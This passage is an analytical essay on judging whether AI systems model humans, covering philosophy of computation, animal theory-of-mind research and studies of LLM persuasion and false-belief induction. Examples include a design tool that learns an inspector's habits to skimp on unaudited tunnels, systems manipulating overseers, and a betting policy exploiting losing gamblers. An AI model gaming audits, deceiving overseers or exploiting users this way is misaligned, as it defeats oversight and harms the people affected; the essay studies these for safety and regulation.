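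Millhouse's requirement makes it harder to ascribe beliefs to clouds, but it doesn't solve the problem of the marketing team, at least for an outside judge. The slogans would be just as easy to sort, and the forty rules would follow the sorting just as well. A judge who relies on behavior still needs to see new situations to detect the difference.

### Could every pattern be real?

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, rejects attempts to separate real patterns from others. Scientists can describe any set of data as the sum of any pattern they choose and a remainder, which they call noise, and doing so is often useful. For example, oceanographers find three patterns in measurements of sea level: a bulge of about twenty kilometers at the equator due to the Earth's rotation, hills and valleys of around 150 meters due to uneven gravity, and a difference of 0.2 meters between the two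 ends of the Panama Canal due to factors such as winds and currents. Each pattern counts as noise when scientists pick out one of the others, but each has a real cause. McAllister concludes that every pattern in a set of data is evidence of something in the world.

McAllister's view admits too many patterns for the judge's purposes. Take the pattern "offer A whenever the visit falls in an even minute". If the system ignores the clock, this description will be wrong about half the time, and McAllister would say that the pattern is in the log with 50% noise. But the log of any other system that ignores the clock would contain it with the same noise, so finding it provides no evidence about this system. Dennett's definition excludes the pattern without an arbitrary cutoff, because a description that is wrong half the time saves no space over recording the offers directly.

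McAllister has a better argument about noise. Whether a pattern shortens the description depends partly on what else affected the data. Suppose the site's engineers run an experiment in which they decide nine offers in ten by tossing a coin, and the system chooses the rest as before. Even a perfect description of the system would now be wrong about 45% of the time. Over 10,000 offers, it would save only about 72 bits, far fewer than the 2,600 needed to write the psychological description for forty situations. The pattern fails the test although the system hasn't changed. Over a million offers, the saving is about 7,200 bits and the pattern passes. If an ascription fails on a short or noisy log, the judge should collect more data before concluding that the system lacks the knowledge.

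The philosopher David Wallace uses Dennett's idea to explain how a fluid can be real when it consists only of atoms. On this account, fluids exist because the theory of fluids explains and predicts things that physicists could not work out atom by atom. Yet Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, asks what the word "real" adds. A scientist who uses a pattern without calling it real does nothing differently from one who calls it real. Similarly, two auditors might agree on the number of bits saved and on how the system behaves in new situations, but disagree about whether its belief is real. No further observation of its offers would settle their disagreement.

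Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, thinks that another mark of real things is that they appear in several independent kinds of data, as the objects of science usually do. The Game of Life makes this easy to overlook because a glider appears in only one kind, the states of the cells. For example, some physicists accepted atoms only after Jean Perrin had calculated their number by quite different methods and got matching results. Geologists accepted tectonic plates when magnetic measurements of the ocean floor agreed with older evidence from rocks and fossils.

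By this standard, a log of choices between two slogans is weak evidence, even if it compresses well. If the system believes that losing customers want their money back, that belief should also help predict when it sends messages, how large a bonus it offers, and how it answers a customer who says they are about to stop. If each of these needs its own explanation, the auditor has found a pattern in how the system chooses slogans but has little reason to think the pattern extends further.

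## The objection that everything would then model humans

A judge may be tempted to skip most of these tests. Once an investigator has shown that a policy gains from a human tendency, it seems natural to conclude that the policy has a human model, since nothing could profit from people so reliably without one. Critics answer that this standard would make the term "human model" useless. Their argument is:

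1. Anything that reliably succeeds because of how people behave has a human model.
2. A slot machine succeeds because some players chase their losses, and a doorstop succeeds because people walk around it instead of kicking it away.
3. So slot machines and doorstops have human models, just as a fishing lure has a model of fish.
4. Almost everything people make succeeds because of how people behave, so a rule against human models would forbid almost everything.

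If a regulator exempted things that succeed without predicting anyone, the rule would forbid almost nothing. The exemption would also cover the betting policy, which doesn't output predictions, and any other system built not to output them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is plainly true, so anyone who wants a usable rule has to replace the first premise with a narrower one.

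### A doorstop's beliefs about people

The doorstop example comes from Virgo and colleagues, whose theorem lets an observer ascribe beliefs to anything that reliably keeps some condition satisfied. Here the condition is that a door stays open. The doorstop has no sensors, and its state never changes. The observer takes the set of all situations in the building from which the door will stay open for good, and can then ascribe to the doorstop the belief that the actual situation is in that set.

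If people work in the building, the collection leaves out every situation in which someone is about to kick the doorstop away, so the doorstop "believes" that nobody will. This belief covers every person in the building and can be as complicated as the building.

Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial. The doorstop always has the same belief, however complicated, so the belief never helps explain why the doorstop does one thing rather than another. The size of an ascribed model is therefore no evidence that a system has a model in any interesting sense.

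### Rocks and walls that run programs

Some philosophers have defended the more extreme claim that almost any object runs almost any program. If they are right, and knowing people means running the right program, then a rock knows people. David Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets out and criticizes Hilary Putnam's 1988 argument for the claim. Consider a rock between 12:00 and 12:07, and a program that alternates between two states, X and Y, once a minute.

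1. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Call its conditions during the seven minutes s1 to s7.
2. Say that the rock is "in X" when it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and "in Y" when it is in s2, s4 or s6.
3. The rock then goes through X, Y, X, Y, X, Y, X, exactly as the program does.

The same trick works for any program that takes no input, because we can group the rock's conditions to match the program's states. If X stands for "this gambler wants their money back" and Y for "this gambler is content", then by this reasoning the rock's conditions represent the gambler's moods.

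The philosopher John Searle similarly claims, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between states. But he sees a deeper problem, which is that a physical state counts as a step in a computation only if some observer treats it as one. Carburetors, by contrast, are defined by their physical effects, so they can't be made out of just any material.

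Chalmers replies that the rock matches only what the program happened to do. To run a program, a system must also be such that *if* it were in a given state, it would move to the right next state. The rock fails this requirement because, if its surroundings had been slightly different at 12:01, it might have ended up in a condition that belongs to neither group. Also, if the program has states that it didn't enter during those seven minutes, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

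Chalmers then asks whether the problem returns if the rock has two extra parts. A *clock* goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial* stays at whatever setting it is given. For any program that takes no input, we match the clock's states at the dial's first setting to the program's run from its starting state. At the second setting, we match them to a run from a state the first run missed, and so on until the runs cover every state of the program. Any object with a clock and a dial therefore runs every such program.

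Chalmers accepts this result, because such programs are too simple to describe a mind. A videotape of someone's life goes through the right states in the right order, but it would do so whatever happened to the person. A mind has to be able to respond differently if events turn out differently, which neither the improved rock nor Searle's wall can do.

The problem remains for systems that respond to inputs and also keep a record of them. Chalmers shows that any system with such a record and a dial runs *every* program that would give the same outputs. For example, one program might always print 0, while another works out whether its input is a prime number and then prints 0 either way. If we add a recorder and a dial to a machine running the first program, it also counts as running the second.

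Chalmers finds this troubling and proposes a stricter definition, which requires the program's state to have several parts that can vary independently, each located in its own region of the machine. A machine could still meet this definition trivially if each part recorded what all the others had done. But with only three parts, each record would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times as long.

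For a judge who sees only behavior, the result about recorders matters more than the one about rocks. Suppose the betting site logs every result it sends to the policy. By the simpler definition, the policy, together with its log and a dial, runs every program that would make the same offers, including one with a state that means "wants their money back". The judge can therefore rule out rocks and walls because they don't respond to what people do, but can't use offers alone to choose between two inner programs that always respond in the same way. Chalmers's stricter definition might distinguish them, but only for someone who can examine the system's internal workings.

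Researchers who look inside neural networks have met the same problem. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a network that learned to tell whether two pairs of objects either both match or both differ. The obvious method is to compare the objects within each pair and then compare the two results. Researchers found this method in the network only after rotating the mathematical space of a layer's activity, since looking for groups of neurons that held the intermediate results had not revealed it. Some translation of the network's activity is therefore necessary, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that if the translation can be arbitrarily complex, we can read any algorithm into any network.

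### The doorstop and the detective

One way to narrow the first premise is to treat having a model as a matter of degree. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules people out. Suppose the detective starts with eight suspects. A witness clears four, a train ticket clears two more, and a fingerprint clears one of the last two. If the witness had cleared the other four instead, the detective would suspect someone else. So the beliefs we ascribe to the detective depend on what the detective has found out, and explain whom the detective questions next.

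Virgo and colleagues expect many systems to fall between these two, but they don't offer a measure. The betting policy is one such system, since the beliefs we ascribe to it change with a customer's recent results, but no evidence could lead it to conclude that this customer never chases losses. A slot machine with fixed odds is closer to the doorstop because, although its reels move, nothing in it depends on the player's habits.

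The ascribed beliefs have to change in response to something the system receives from the people they are about. Changing over time isn't enough. We could ascribe to a clock the belief that people are eating lunch when it shows noon and the belief that they are asleep when it shows three in the morning. These beliefs would vary with the clock's state and often be true. But if the whole town moved lunch to two o'clock, we would still be ascribing to the clock, at noon, the belief that people are eating lunch.

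### Changing the person

An investigator can test for this by changing the person and checking whether the system's action changes. John Wentworth gives the reasoning in a comment on a post by Alex Flint. An agent with no information that distinguishes two situations has to act the same way in both, just as a medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart must treat them alike. So if a system consistently treats two people differently, it has some information about a difference between them.

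The test is too easy to pass unless we specify which difference counts. An automatic door responds to people, but only to their presence. The table compares several systems in this respect.

| System | Its action changes with | Its action ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machine with fixed odds | Nothing about the player | Everything about the player |
| Automatic door | Whether someone is approaching | The person's habits |
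| Betting policy | The customer's last three results | Whether this customer chases losses |
| Shannon's matching pennies machine | How this player reacts to wins and losses | Any pattern outside its eight situations |
| Chatbot trained on users' approval | Signs that a user is gullible | Gullibility that a user gives no sign of |

An investigator who wants to show that a system responds to a tendency has to change the tendency and keep everything else the same. Shannon's machine passes this test because it will soon play differently against two players who have identical results but react differently. The betting policy treats everyone with the same record alike, so it fails.

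In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (2021), Flint adapts this test to measure how much a system has learned. In the example, a computer searching the sky for a satellite has only enough power to send it one message. At first, its prospects are about the same wherever the satellite is. As signals come in and it settles on a position, its prospects improve if the satellite is there and worsen if it is anywhere else. Flint infers that a system with knowledge has committed itself to the world being a certain way, so it should do badly if somebody suddenly changes the world.

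Another of Flint's examples is a go-kart that uses a camera to plan its turns. Suppose we freeze the world as it enters a right-hand bend and replace the bend with a left-hand one. The go-kart has already begun to turn right, so it takes the new bend worse than if it had approached it normally. A simpler go-kart drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects its direction and continues. The swap makes no difference to it, so by this test it had no knowledge of the bend.

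We can do the same at the betting site. Suppose a customer on a winning run takes over the account of someone who has just lost three bets, and the record still shows those losses. The policy shows slogan A and takes an average of $15, instead of the $20 it would have taken if it had followed the newcomer from the start. Once the newcomer has placed three bets, the record is accurate again and the gap closes. A slot machine would take as much from the newcomer as if they had been playing all along.

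The critic can still ask when the history starts. A policy moved to a town where customers don't chase their losses will do worse than a policy trained there, so by the same test it accumulated knowledge of the first town's people during training. But a lure that a fisherman has refined over many years to catch trout will also do worse with carp than one refined for carp. If training counts as part of the policy's history, it is hard to see why the years of refinement don't count as part of the lure's. The swap test excludes lures and slot machines only if the judge counts just what a system picks up while it is running. The judge must then credit everything earlier to the training process or the designer.

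### Counting bits about people

Another reply is that lures and slot machines do contain information about their targets, but only a little. The mutual information between two variables can't be greater than the uncertainty about either one, so the number of possible designs limits how much a design can carry. Suppose a manufacturer tries 1,024 slot machine designs and keeps the one that earns most. Since 1,024 is 2^10, the choice can carry at most 10 bits about the players.

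Suppose a program sorts users into 16 types and has a table that gives each type one of four actions. There are 4^16 = 2^32 possible tables, so the table can carry at most 32 bits about people. The limit for the betting policy is 8 bits, because it assigns one of two offers to each of eight records. The limit for an 8-billion-parameter language model is more than 10^11 bits.

These ceilings support the idea that models come in degrees, but they don't put systems in the order we would expect. The slot machine's ceiling is higher than the betting policy's, although its behavior doesn't depend on who is playing. The order is more sensible if we separately measure how much a system's *action* reveals about the person present. The slot machine's action reveals nothing. The program with 16 user types can reveal up to 2 bits each time it acts, since it has four actions. If half of the betting site's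 customers are on a losing run, each of the policy's offers reveals exactly 1 bit, namely whether this customer is one of them.

The actual amount of information can also be far below the maximum. If a slot machine won because it broke down least often, the same design would have won with any players, so its selection carries no information about their habits.

More information doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge. In the post series *The accumulation of knowledge* (2021), Flint asks what it means, physically, for knowledge to accumulate in some region of the world, and rejects mutual information as the answer. One counterexample is a third go-kart, which bumps its way around the track like the simple one but saves readings from many sensors to a hard drive. It holds more information about the track than the go-kart that plans its turns, but that information doesn't improve its driving.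 Similarly, the betting site's database contains far more information about gamblers than the policy does, but makes no decisions.

A natural repair is to count only information that helps a system act effectively, as the swap test does. Flint argues that this leaves out too much. Suppose a ship's crew draws an accurate map of a coast, and the ship sinks before anyone uses it. The map never affected an action, so by the swap test there was no knowledge on board, although anyone who had visited the ship would have seen knowledge accumulating. Flint doesn't have a definition that handles both the hard drive and the map. A judge who relies on behavior can catch the mistake in the hard drive example but not the one in the map example, because information that a policy never uses doesn't affect its behavior.

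Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for a part of a system to represent something. The part must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information to perform its task, and the part must be able to misrepresent the thing. The doorstop fails the first condition because a state that never changes can't carry information, and the hard drive fails the second. The betting policy's record meets all three for recent losses, since the policy acts on the record and a canceled bet can make it wrong.

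### What each reason for avoiding human models requires

Which of these notions is right, if any, depends on why we want to know. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives different dangers as reasons to avoid human models, and each depends on something different about the system.

Independent audits take the least information to spoil, because any information about how the inspectors judge can do it. Suppose a tool designs 1,024 tunnels for a transit system, and the inspector always examines only the one nearest the office. Without information about this habit, a tool that skimps on 1,023 of the tunnels has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing. Ten bits are enough to identify the inspected tunnel, and a tool with those ten bits can skimp on all the others and pass every time.

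The tool doesn't need to update its beliefs the way the detective does. What its bits are about matters more than how many it has. A tool that stored the heights of a million passengers would hold millions of bits about people, but none would help it deceive the inspector. If the inspector began to choose tunnels at random, the ten bits would be worthless, even though the tool had not changed.

Manipulating overseers takes more than exploiting customers, because a system has to foresee how its overseers would respond to actions it hasn't tried. The betting policy can exploit a customer with one of two slogans, but it couldn't plan how to hide a fault from an engineer. The tests with new slogans and new goals are therefore more relevant to manipulation than a count of bits.

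Two other dangers, a badly encoded objective and threats from outsiders, arise when the system's *goal* refers to what people value. A system can have detailed information about people without such a goal. The betting policy's goal is money, so nobody could influence it by threatening to make its customers miserable.

Mind crime requires something inside the system to have whatever makes people matter morally. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) notes that some people use Conant and Ashby's theorem, that a good regulator must contain a model, to argue that machines could be conscious. It replies that a thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature in this sense, and nobody concludes that it is conscious.

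Tests of what a system *would* do may not be relevant to mind crime. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, imagines a robot that supposedly has experiences because of the program it runs. While it looks at a red square, engineers delete the unused parts of the program one at a time, until the robot can only go through the sequence of states it was going through anyway. Bishop finds it absurd that deleting an unused instruction could make the red fade, so he concludes that the stripped robot has the same experience as the original. Chalmers objects that the stripped robot no longer responds to its input and acts like a clockwork toy. If Bishop is right, we can't learn anything about what a system feels by testing how it would respond to different inputs.

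Unexpected agents could arise if the system predicts people by searching through possible reasoners for one that behaves as people do. An eight-entry table, a slot machine and a lure are too simple to carry out such a search.

The critic's argument depends on using the phrase "has a human model" for different things. A slot machine has one in the sense that its design may carry a few bits of information about players, but that doesn't imply it has one in the sense that raises concerns about manipulation or mind crime.

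### Where to draw the line

The critic can reply that a regulator still has to decide how much human modeling is too much, and that nobody has justified a threshold that would, for example, allow 32 bits but not 33. Kumar and Garrabrant treat human modeling as a yes-or-no choice that designers should make early. They write that if it is a good idea, it is important to do it very well, and if it is a bad one, it is best not to do it at all. Measuring human modeling on a scale doesn't determine which side of that choice a system falls on.

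Regulators often use somewhat arbitrary thresholds, such as speed limits, which work because the police can measure speed and faster driving is usually more dangerous. But nobody can measure how many bits of information about people a large system contains, and the tunnels show that ten bits can be more dangerous than millions. The critic is therefore right that no single number of bits could define a human model.

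For a particular purpose, however, we can sometimes justify a number. Suppose the inspector wants to catch any tool that skimps on at least half of the tunnels, and examines 17 of them at random. A tool with no information about the choice escapes less than once in 2^17 (131,072) attempts. Each bit it receives about the choice can at most double its chances, so with ten bits it still escapes less than once in 128 attempts, or 0.8% of the time. If the inspector can tolerate a 1% risk, ten bits are acceptable. The same ten bits defeated the audit completely when the inspector examined a single tunnel. Nobody has a comparable calculation for manipulation, because nobody can list everything that a manipulative system might do with what it knows.

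A strict definition, under which a human model must be a separate component that outputs predictions, avoids the threshold problem but exempts some harmful systems. The betting policy would be exempt even though it takes an extra $10 from each customer on a losing run. Developers could also train a policy against a predictor of human behavior and remove the predictor before release. The adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' space-bar task was trained in much this way, and it still exploited the volunteers without the predictor.

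A definition of modeling that requires beliefs that respond to evidence, as the detective's do, would still miss some exploitative systems. The manufacturer's best slot machine out of 1,024 doesn't respond to anyone, and it may exploit more people than the betting policy does. A regulator who wants to prevent exploitation should therefore prohibit exploitation itself, measured by the surplus over the baseline, because that rule doesn't depend on what counts as a model. The rule won't help with mind crime or unexpected agents. A strict definition makes sense for those, but an inspector would have to look inside the system to apply it.

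A rule could instead restrict what a system learns from. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. A regulator could enforce such a rule by checking the training data, without deciding what the system knows. The rule would allow the doorstop and restrict the betting policy, which learned from customers' stakes. But it would also restrict the manufacturer who tested 1,024 slot machines on players, and every company that runs A/B tests on its web pages. The regulator would still have to decide how much human data is too much.

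## Saying what the policy knows: minds, habits or response rates

Suppose a judge has granted that a system knows something about the people it exploits. The judge still has to say what it knows. A system that shows slogan A to losing customers might know any of three things:

- a response rate: after three losses, offer A brings in $30 and offer B $20
- a habit: people who have just lost bet more if an offer mentions winning it back
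- a fact about minds: people who have lost money want it back, and this wish makes them bet again

Any of these would lead to the same offers for ordinary customers. The offers would differ for unusual customers, such as one who lost three bets overnight and hasn't checked the results.

| Customer | Knows response rates | Knows the habit | Knows about minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost three bets and saw the results | Shows A | Shows A | Shows A |
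| Lost three bets on a rival site and mentions it | Goes by its own site's record | Shows A | Shows A |
| Lost three bets but hasn't seen the results | Shows A | Shows A | Shows B |
| Won, but misread the result and writes "lost again" | Shows B | Shows B | Shows A |

The eight-entry policy always acts as the "response rates" column describes, because its only input is the site's record. The policy's choices show only which offer brings in more, so even "response rates" overstates what they show.

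A chatbot that talks to customers could make every choice in the "minds" column. A skeptic can still say that it knows only a more detailed habit, that people bet more after they open a losing result or write that they have lost. Knowing this habit would lead to the same choices without any knowledge of wishes or beliefs. Researchers who study animals have argued about this kind of reply for decades.

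### The argument over chimpanzees

In 1978 the primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024), Dennett, Bennett and the philosopher Gilbert Harman replied that a good test needs an animal and another agent who believe different things. If both know where the food is, the animal can predict the other's behavior just from what it knows itself. Dennett suggested letting a chimpanzee watch someone put a key in one box and go away, and then watch a second person move the key to another box. A chimpanzee that understands beliefs should expect the first person to look in the original box.

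The psychologist Daniel Povinelli let chimpanzees choose which of two people to beg for food. They avoided people who had their backs turned but begged from people with buckets over their heads. Chimpanzees did better in 2000, when Brian Hare and colleagues made them compete. A low-ranking chimpanzee faced a dominant chimpanzee across an enclosure, with some food in the open and some behind a barrier that hid it from the dominant one. The low-ranking animal reliably went for the hidden food.

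Povinelli and other skeptics answered with what researchers now call the *logical problem*. Nobody observes another's mind directly, so a chimpanzee can only judge what a rival sees from cues such as the direction of its head. A chimpanzee that relies on a rule about those cues ("a dominant takes food when nothing stands between its face and the food") would make the same predictions as one that thinks the dominant sees the food. *We don't need a microscope to explore the chimpanzee's mind* (2004) adds that a mind reader has to interpret behavior before it can ascribe mental states, so any success at reading minds includes some success at reading behavior, which may be enough to explain the result.

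*Chimpanzee minds* suggests that humans and chimpanzees may behave in very similar ways, though only humans also explain that behavior in terms of mental states. If so, even a long list of successes would not show that chimpanzees think about minds.

The logical problem could also rule out mind reading in humans, because people have to infer one another's thoughts from behavior too. The philosopher Cameron Buckner points out that humans would also fail a test of "genuine" mind reading that excluded all behavioral cues. The judge therefore needs a standard that behavior could meet at least in principle.

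### One variable in place of many rules

In *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, Whiten (2011) takes up this question. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner (2016), in *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors*, describe Whiten's criterion as follows: an animal represents a mental state when it groups various causes and effects under a common internal code, which psychologists call an *intervening variable*.

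Suppose the chatbot treats four things as signs that a customer wants to win back lost money: three losses, a complaint about losing, a doubled stake, and a return to the site late at night. Suppose also that these signs affect five of its decisions: the slogan, the bonus, the tone, the sport it suggests, and when it sends a message. Linking every sign directly to every decision would take 4 × 5 = 20 links. If every sign instead feeds into one variable, and that variable affects every decision, the system needs only 4 + 5 = 9.

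Both sides of the chimpanzee debate have appealed to simplicity. According to *Snipping or Editing?*, advocates of mind reading say that it provides a single explanation for many behaviors, whereas skeptics say that a chimpanzee that reads minds would still need the behavior rules, so attributing mind reading to it adds an unnecessary variable. The philosophers Logan Fletcher and Peter Carruthers counted at least nine separate rules in one skeptical account of the chimpanzee experiments, and later experiments would require more.

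If a system can still learn, the judge can test for a common variable without counting rules. Suppose the engineers train only the chatbot's choice of slogan, so that it shows slogan A to customers who cancel a withdrawal. If the chatbot has one variable for whether a customer wants money back, canceled withdrawals should also change the bonuses it offers and the timing of its messages. A system with separate rules would change only the slogan.

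Passing this test still wouldn't show that the variable stands for a wish. Povinelli and a colleague accept that chimpanzees may use intervening variables but think these variables stand for behavior. The chatbot's variable might similarly stand for a phase of heavy betting.

This explanation works less well when an animal reacts differently to the same movement. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned toward a second bucket of food. The chimpanzees hurried to that bucket first. If a walkie-talkie had just sounded from the same direction, they stayed where they were for longer, presumably because they thought the person was going to fetch it. A rule about movements alone can't explain this difference, so a skeptic would have to add a rule about people and noises.

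Skeptics often conclude that an experiment provides no evidence of mind reading once someone has thought of such a rule. Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, objects that this oversimplifies how theory relates to evidence, and argues that the experiments support mind reading but not its rivals.

The timing of an explanation matters. Suppose the judge writes ten new tests. A system that knows about minds would have an 80% chance of passing each, and one that relied on its old habits would have a 50% chance. If the system passes all ten, the odds in favor of minds over old habits rise by a factor of 1.6^10, or about 110. A skeptic can then propose a habit that fits all ten results, but only after seeing them.

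### Barriers and peepholes

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes, a skeptic of claims that chimpanzees read minds, proposed an experiment to separate mind reading from behavior reading. A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, that look the same from the outside except for the color of their frames. It would then meet someone wearing one of the pairs. Since it would never have seen anybody act while wearing them, it would have no rule about how such people behave. It could predict what the wearer would do only from its own experience of seeing or not seeing through the goggles.

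*Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (Kano, Krupenye and colleagues, 2019) reported a version of this test with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape first became familiar with a white cloth barrier. For about half of them it was opaque, and for the rest it was a mesh they could see through up close. From a distance the two looked identical.

All the apes then watched the same video. A man sees a character in an ape costume hide an object in one of two boxes, then goes behind the barrier. While he is there, the character moves the object to the other box and then takes it away. The man returns and reaches toward the middle of the two boxes for six seconds. An ape that thinks he couldn't see through the barrier should expect him to search the box where he saw the object hidden.

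The apes who knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the original box, while those who knew it as see-through showed no preference. A difference this large between the groups would arise by luck about 3% of the time. But only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box during the reach, and the other measure, which box an ape looked at first, showed no difference. With two measures, luck alone would bring at least one below 5% nearly 10% of the time. The result is suggestive, but one such experiment can't settle the question.

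Kano and colleagues acknowledge that a behavioral explanation remains possible. The apes may have learned that the barrier blocks a line of sight, then applied a rule that people search where they last had a clear line to an object. Alternatively, they may have a minimal theory of mind, which tracks where someone last encountered an object but doesn't represent beliefs in full. Researchers could test for this with false beliefs about what an object *is*, which a minimal theory of mind shouldn't be able to track.

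Bugnyar and colleagues tested ravens with no rival present. Ravens guard the food they hide if a rival can see them. Nine ravens learned to look through a peephole into the next room, and later hid food while a loudspeaker in that room played raven sounds. When the peephole was open, they finished hiding the food sooner and went back less often to improve the hiding place than when it was closed, much as they did when other ravens could watch them through a window. How often they went back to look at their hiding places didn't differ significantly between the conditions. But as a group they didn't choose hiding places out of view of the peephole, so they apparently didn't work out exactly what a rival could see. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result in its title for the same kind of barrier test.

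The judge can use the same design. Suppose the betting site introduces two new result banners, one blue and one gray. The chatbot tries both in a test account and finds that the blue one displays the result immediately, while the gray one hides it until the customer taps. It then deals with real customers who have lost and been sent one of these banners but haven't tapped it. If it shows slogan A only to those with blue banners, it can't be following a response rate or a habit learned from customers' reactions to the banners, because it has never seen those reactions. A skeptic could still say that it relies on a rule about what has appeared on people's screens.

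### Persuading a rational bot

In these experiments the subject needs to know only what someone has seen, but exploiting people often requires knowing what they want as well. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) introduces a game that requires both kinds of knowledge. The game is meant to test *planning theory of mind*, the ability to use an understanding of mental states as causes to plan how to change someone's beliefs and, through them, their actions.

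In each game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. In one scenario, each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change three things: the safety of language models, the speed of their development, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts. The target is missing four of them and has its own likes and dislikes.

Moore and colleagues chose the proposals so that the target starts out preferring C and would prefer B if it knew everything. It prefers A only if it learns two particular facts without learning two others. So the persuader has to work out which facts to state and which to withhold. A persuader who states facts at random wins at most 7.5% of games.

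The target in the first experiment was a program that always chose the best proposal according to its assigned values and the facts it had. It answered questions about both but volunteered nothing, and rhetoric had no effect on it. In some games the persuader could read a list of the target's facts and values. In the others Moore and colleagues hid this information, and the persuader had to ask for it.

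The persuaders were 124 people and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. When the information was hidden, o3 won 6% of its games and people won 29%. When it was available, o3 won 65% and people won 22%. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?*, had found the same reversal with an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview.

In the hidden games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the target knew or wanted and stated 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and stated 5.3. Someone who states five different facts at random has a five in six chance of including at least one that would ruin the plan. So o3 asked questions, but it stated more facts than someone who had learned what the target was missing would state.

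### Persuading people

In the second experiment, people took the program's place. Each played a role with assigned values and could earn a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the third, the targets used their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated from a survey. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

| Target | What the target knows and values | o3 | Human persuaders | Statistically significant difference? |
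|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% | Yes |
| Program | Revealed | 65% | 22% | Yes |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% | No |
| People playing a role | Revealed | 66% | 35% | Yes |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | No |
| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | Yes |

Against people playing a role, o3 won about half of the hidden games while asking an average of only 0.4 questions. Moore and colleagues then worked out that the program, given the same facts, would have chosen the persuader's proposal in only 2% of the hidden games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. So nearly all of the success came from something other than stating the right facts.

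The targets almost never chose worse than the program would have, so they weren't simply careless. Some volunteered what they valued. If two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, whereas people may have chosen the one the persuader wanted. Some games also had a proposal that was better for both sides than the target's first choice.

When targets relied on their own values, a persuader could also try to change what they cared about. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. But this experiment was small. Moore and colleagues kept 146 of its 422 games, and excluded most of the others because the targets didn't start with the proposal that their survey answers favored. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games. When they relaxed this rule, o3 still did better than people in the revealed games, but the gap between its own hidden and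 revealed results was no longer significant.

### Two ways to understand other people

Moore and colleagues distinguish *causal* theory of mind, which treats mental states as causes of behavior, from *associative* theory of mind, which links cues to behavior without modeling those causes. They think that people have both and that o3 relies on association. An associative persuader can match a list of someone's likes to a list of facts, or produce familiar arguments that tend to work. It struggles when it has to recognize that it doesn't know what someone wants, find out, and plan accordingly.

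They add that the results don't show why o3 failed. It might have been poor at planning over many steps or at keeping track of what it had learned. It might also have struggled with a target that never offered information unprompted, unlike the people whose conversations it learned from. The program also used another language model to classify the persuader's messages, which introduced some errors.

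The human results give another reason for caution. People lost 71% of the hidden games against the program, and nobody concludes that they lack a theory of mind. They also did no better when they could read what the target knew and valued, so much of the difficulty probably lay in working out which facts to state, which o3 did very well. It had to combine the target's values with the gaps in the target's knowledge, and both changed from game to game, so no fixed argument would have matched its 65% win rate. o3's play therefore reflects more than a response rate, even if o3 won by matching lists.

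The second experiment is the most important for a judge who sees only behavior. A judge who saw only that o3 persuaded people in half of the hidden games might have concluded that it could discover what strangers think. The program showed that it could not, at least in this game. Success with people is weak evidence that a system reads minds, because people are easy to influence in other ways. The judge should therefore include some targets that respond only to the right information.

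### Changing beliefs without conversation

o3 is an old model by now, and newer ones may be better at this. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on producing beliefs through actions. In the classic false-belief test, a child hears that Sally left her marble in a basket and that someone moved it while she was out, and has to say where she will look. Slater and colleagues instead asked models to bring such a situation about. A goal might be that Liam believes the coffee machine is in the kitchen when it is in the lobby. The model could move objects and send characters in or out of rooms. Some goals were about what one character believed another believed.

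GPT-5 achieved about 80% of the 600 goals and was the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 achieved about 48% of the goals that involved false beliefs, and two older Claude models achieved almost none of them. Both people and models produced true beliefs more easily than false ones. Slater and colleagues consider this good news for safety, although the gap was much smaller for GPT-5.

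The models also answered questions about the same situations. In the false-belief cases, GPT-5 achieved the goal by acting but answered the question wrong in 74, and answered correctly but failed to achieve the goal in 62. Someone who tests a system only by asking it about people may therefore underestimate what it can do to them.

This doesn't overturn the result for o3, because the two tests measure different abilities. In Slater and colleagues' game, the characters go wherever the model sends them, and the model doesn't have to discover what anybody wants. The game is closer to the ones in which o3 was given the target's knowledge and values, where o3 did well. A good score shows that GPT-5 can plan several steps to produce a belief, but not that it would ask a stranger the right questions.

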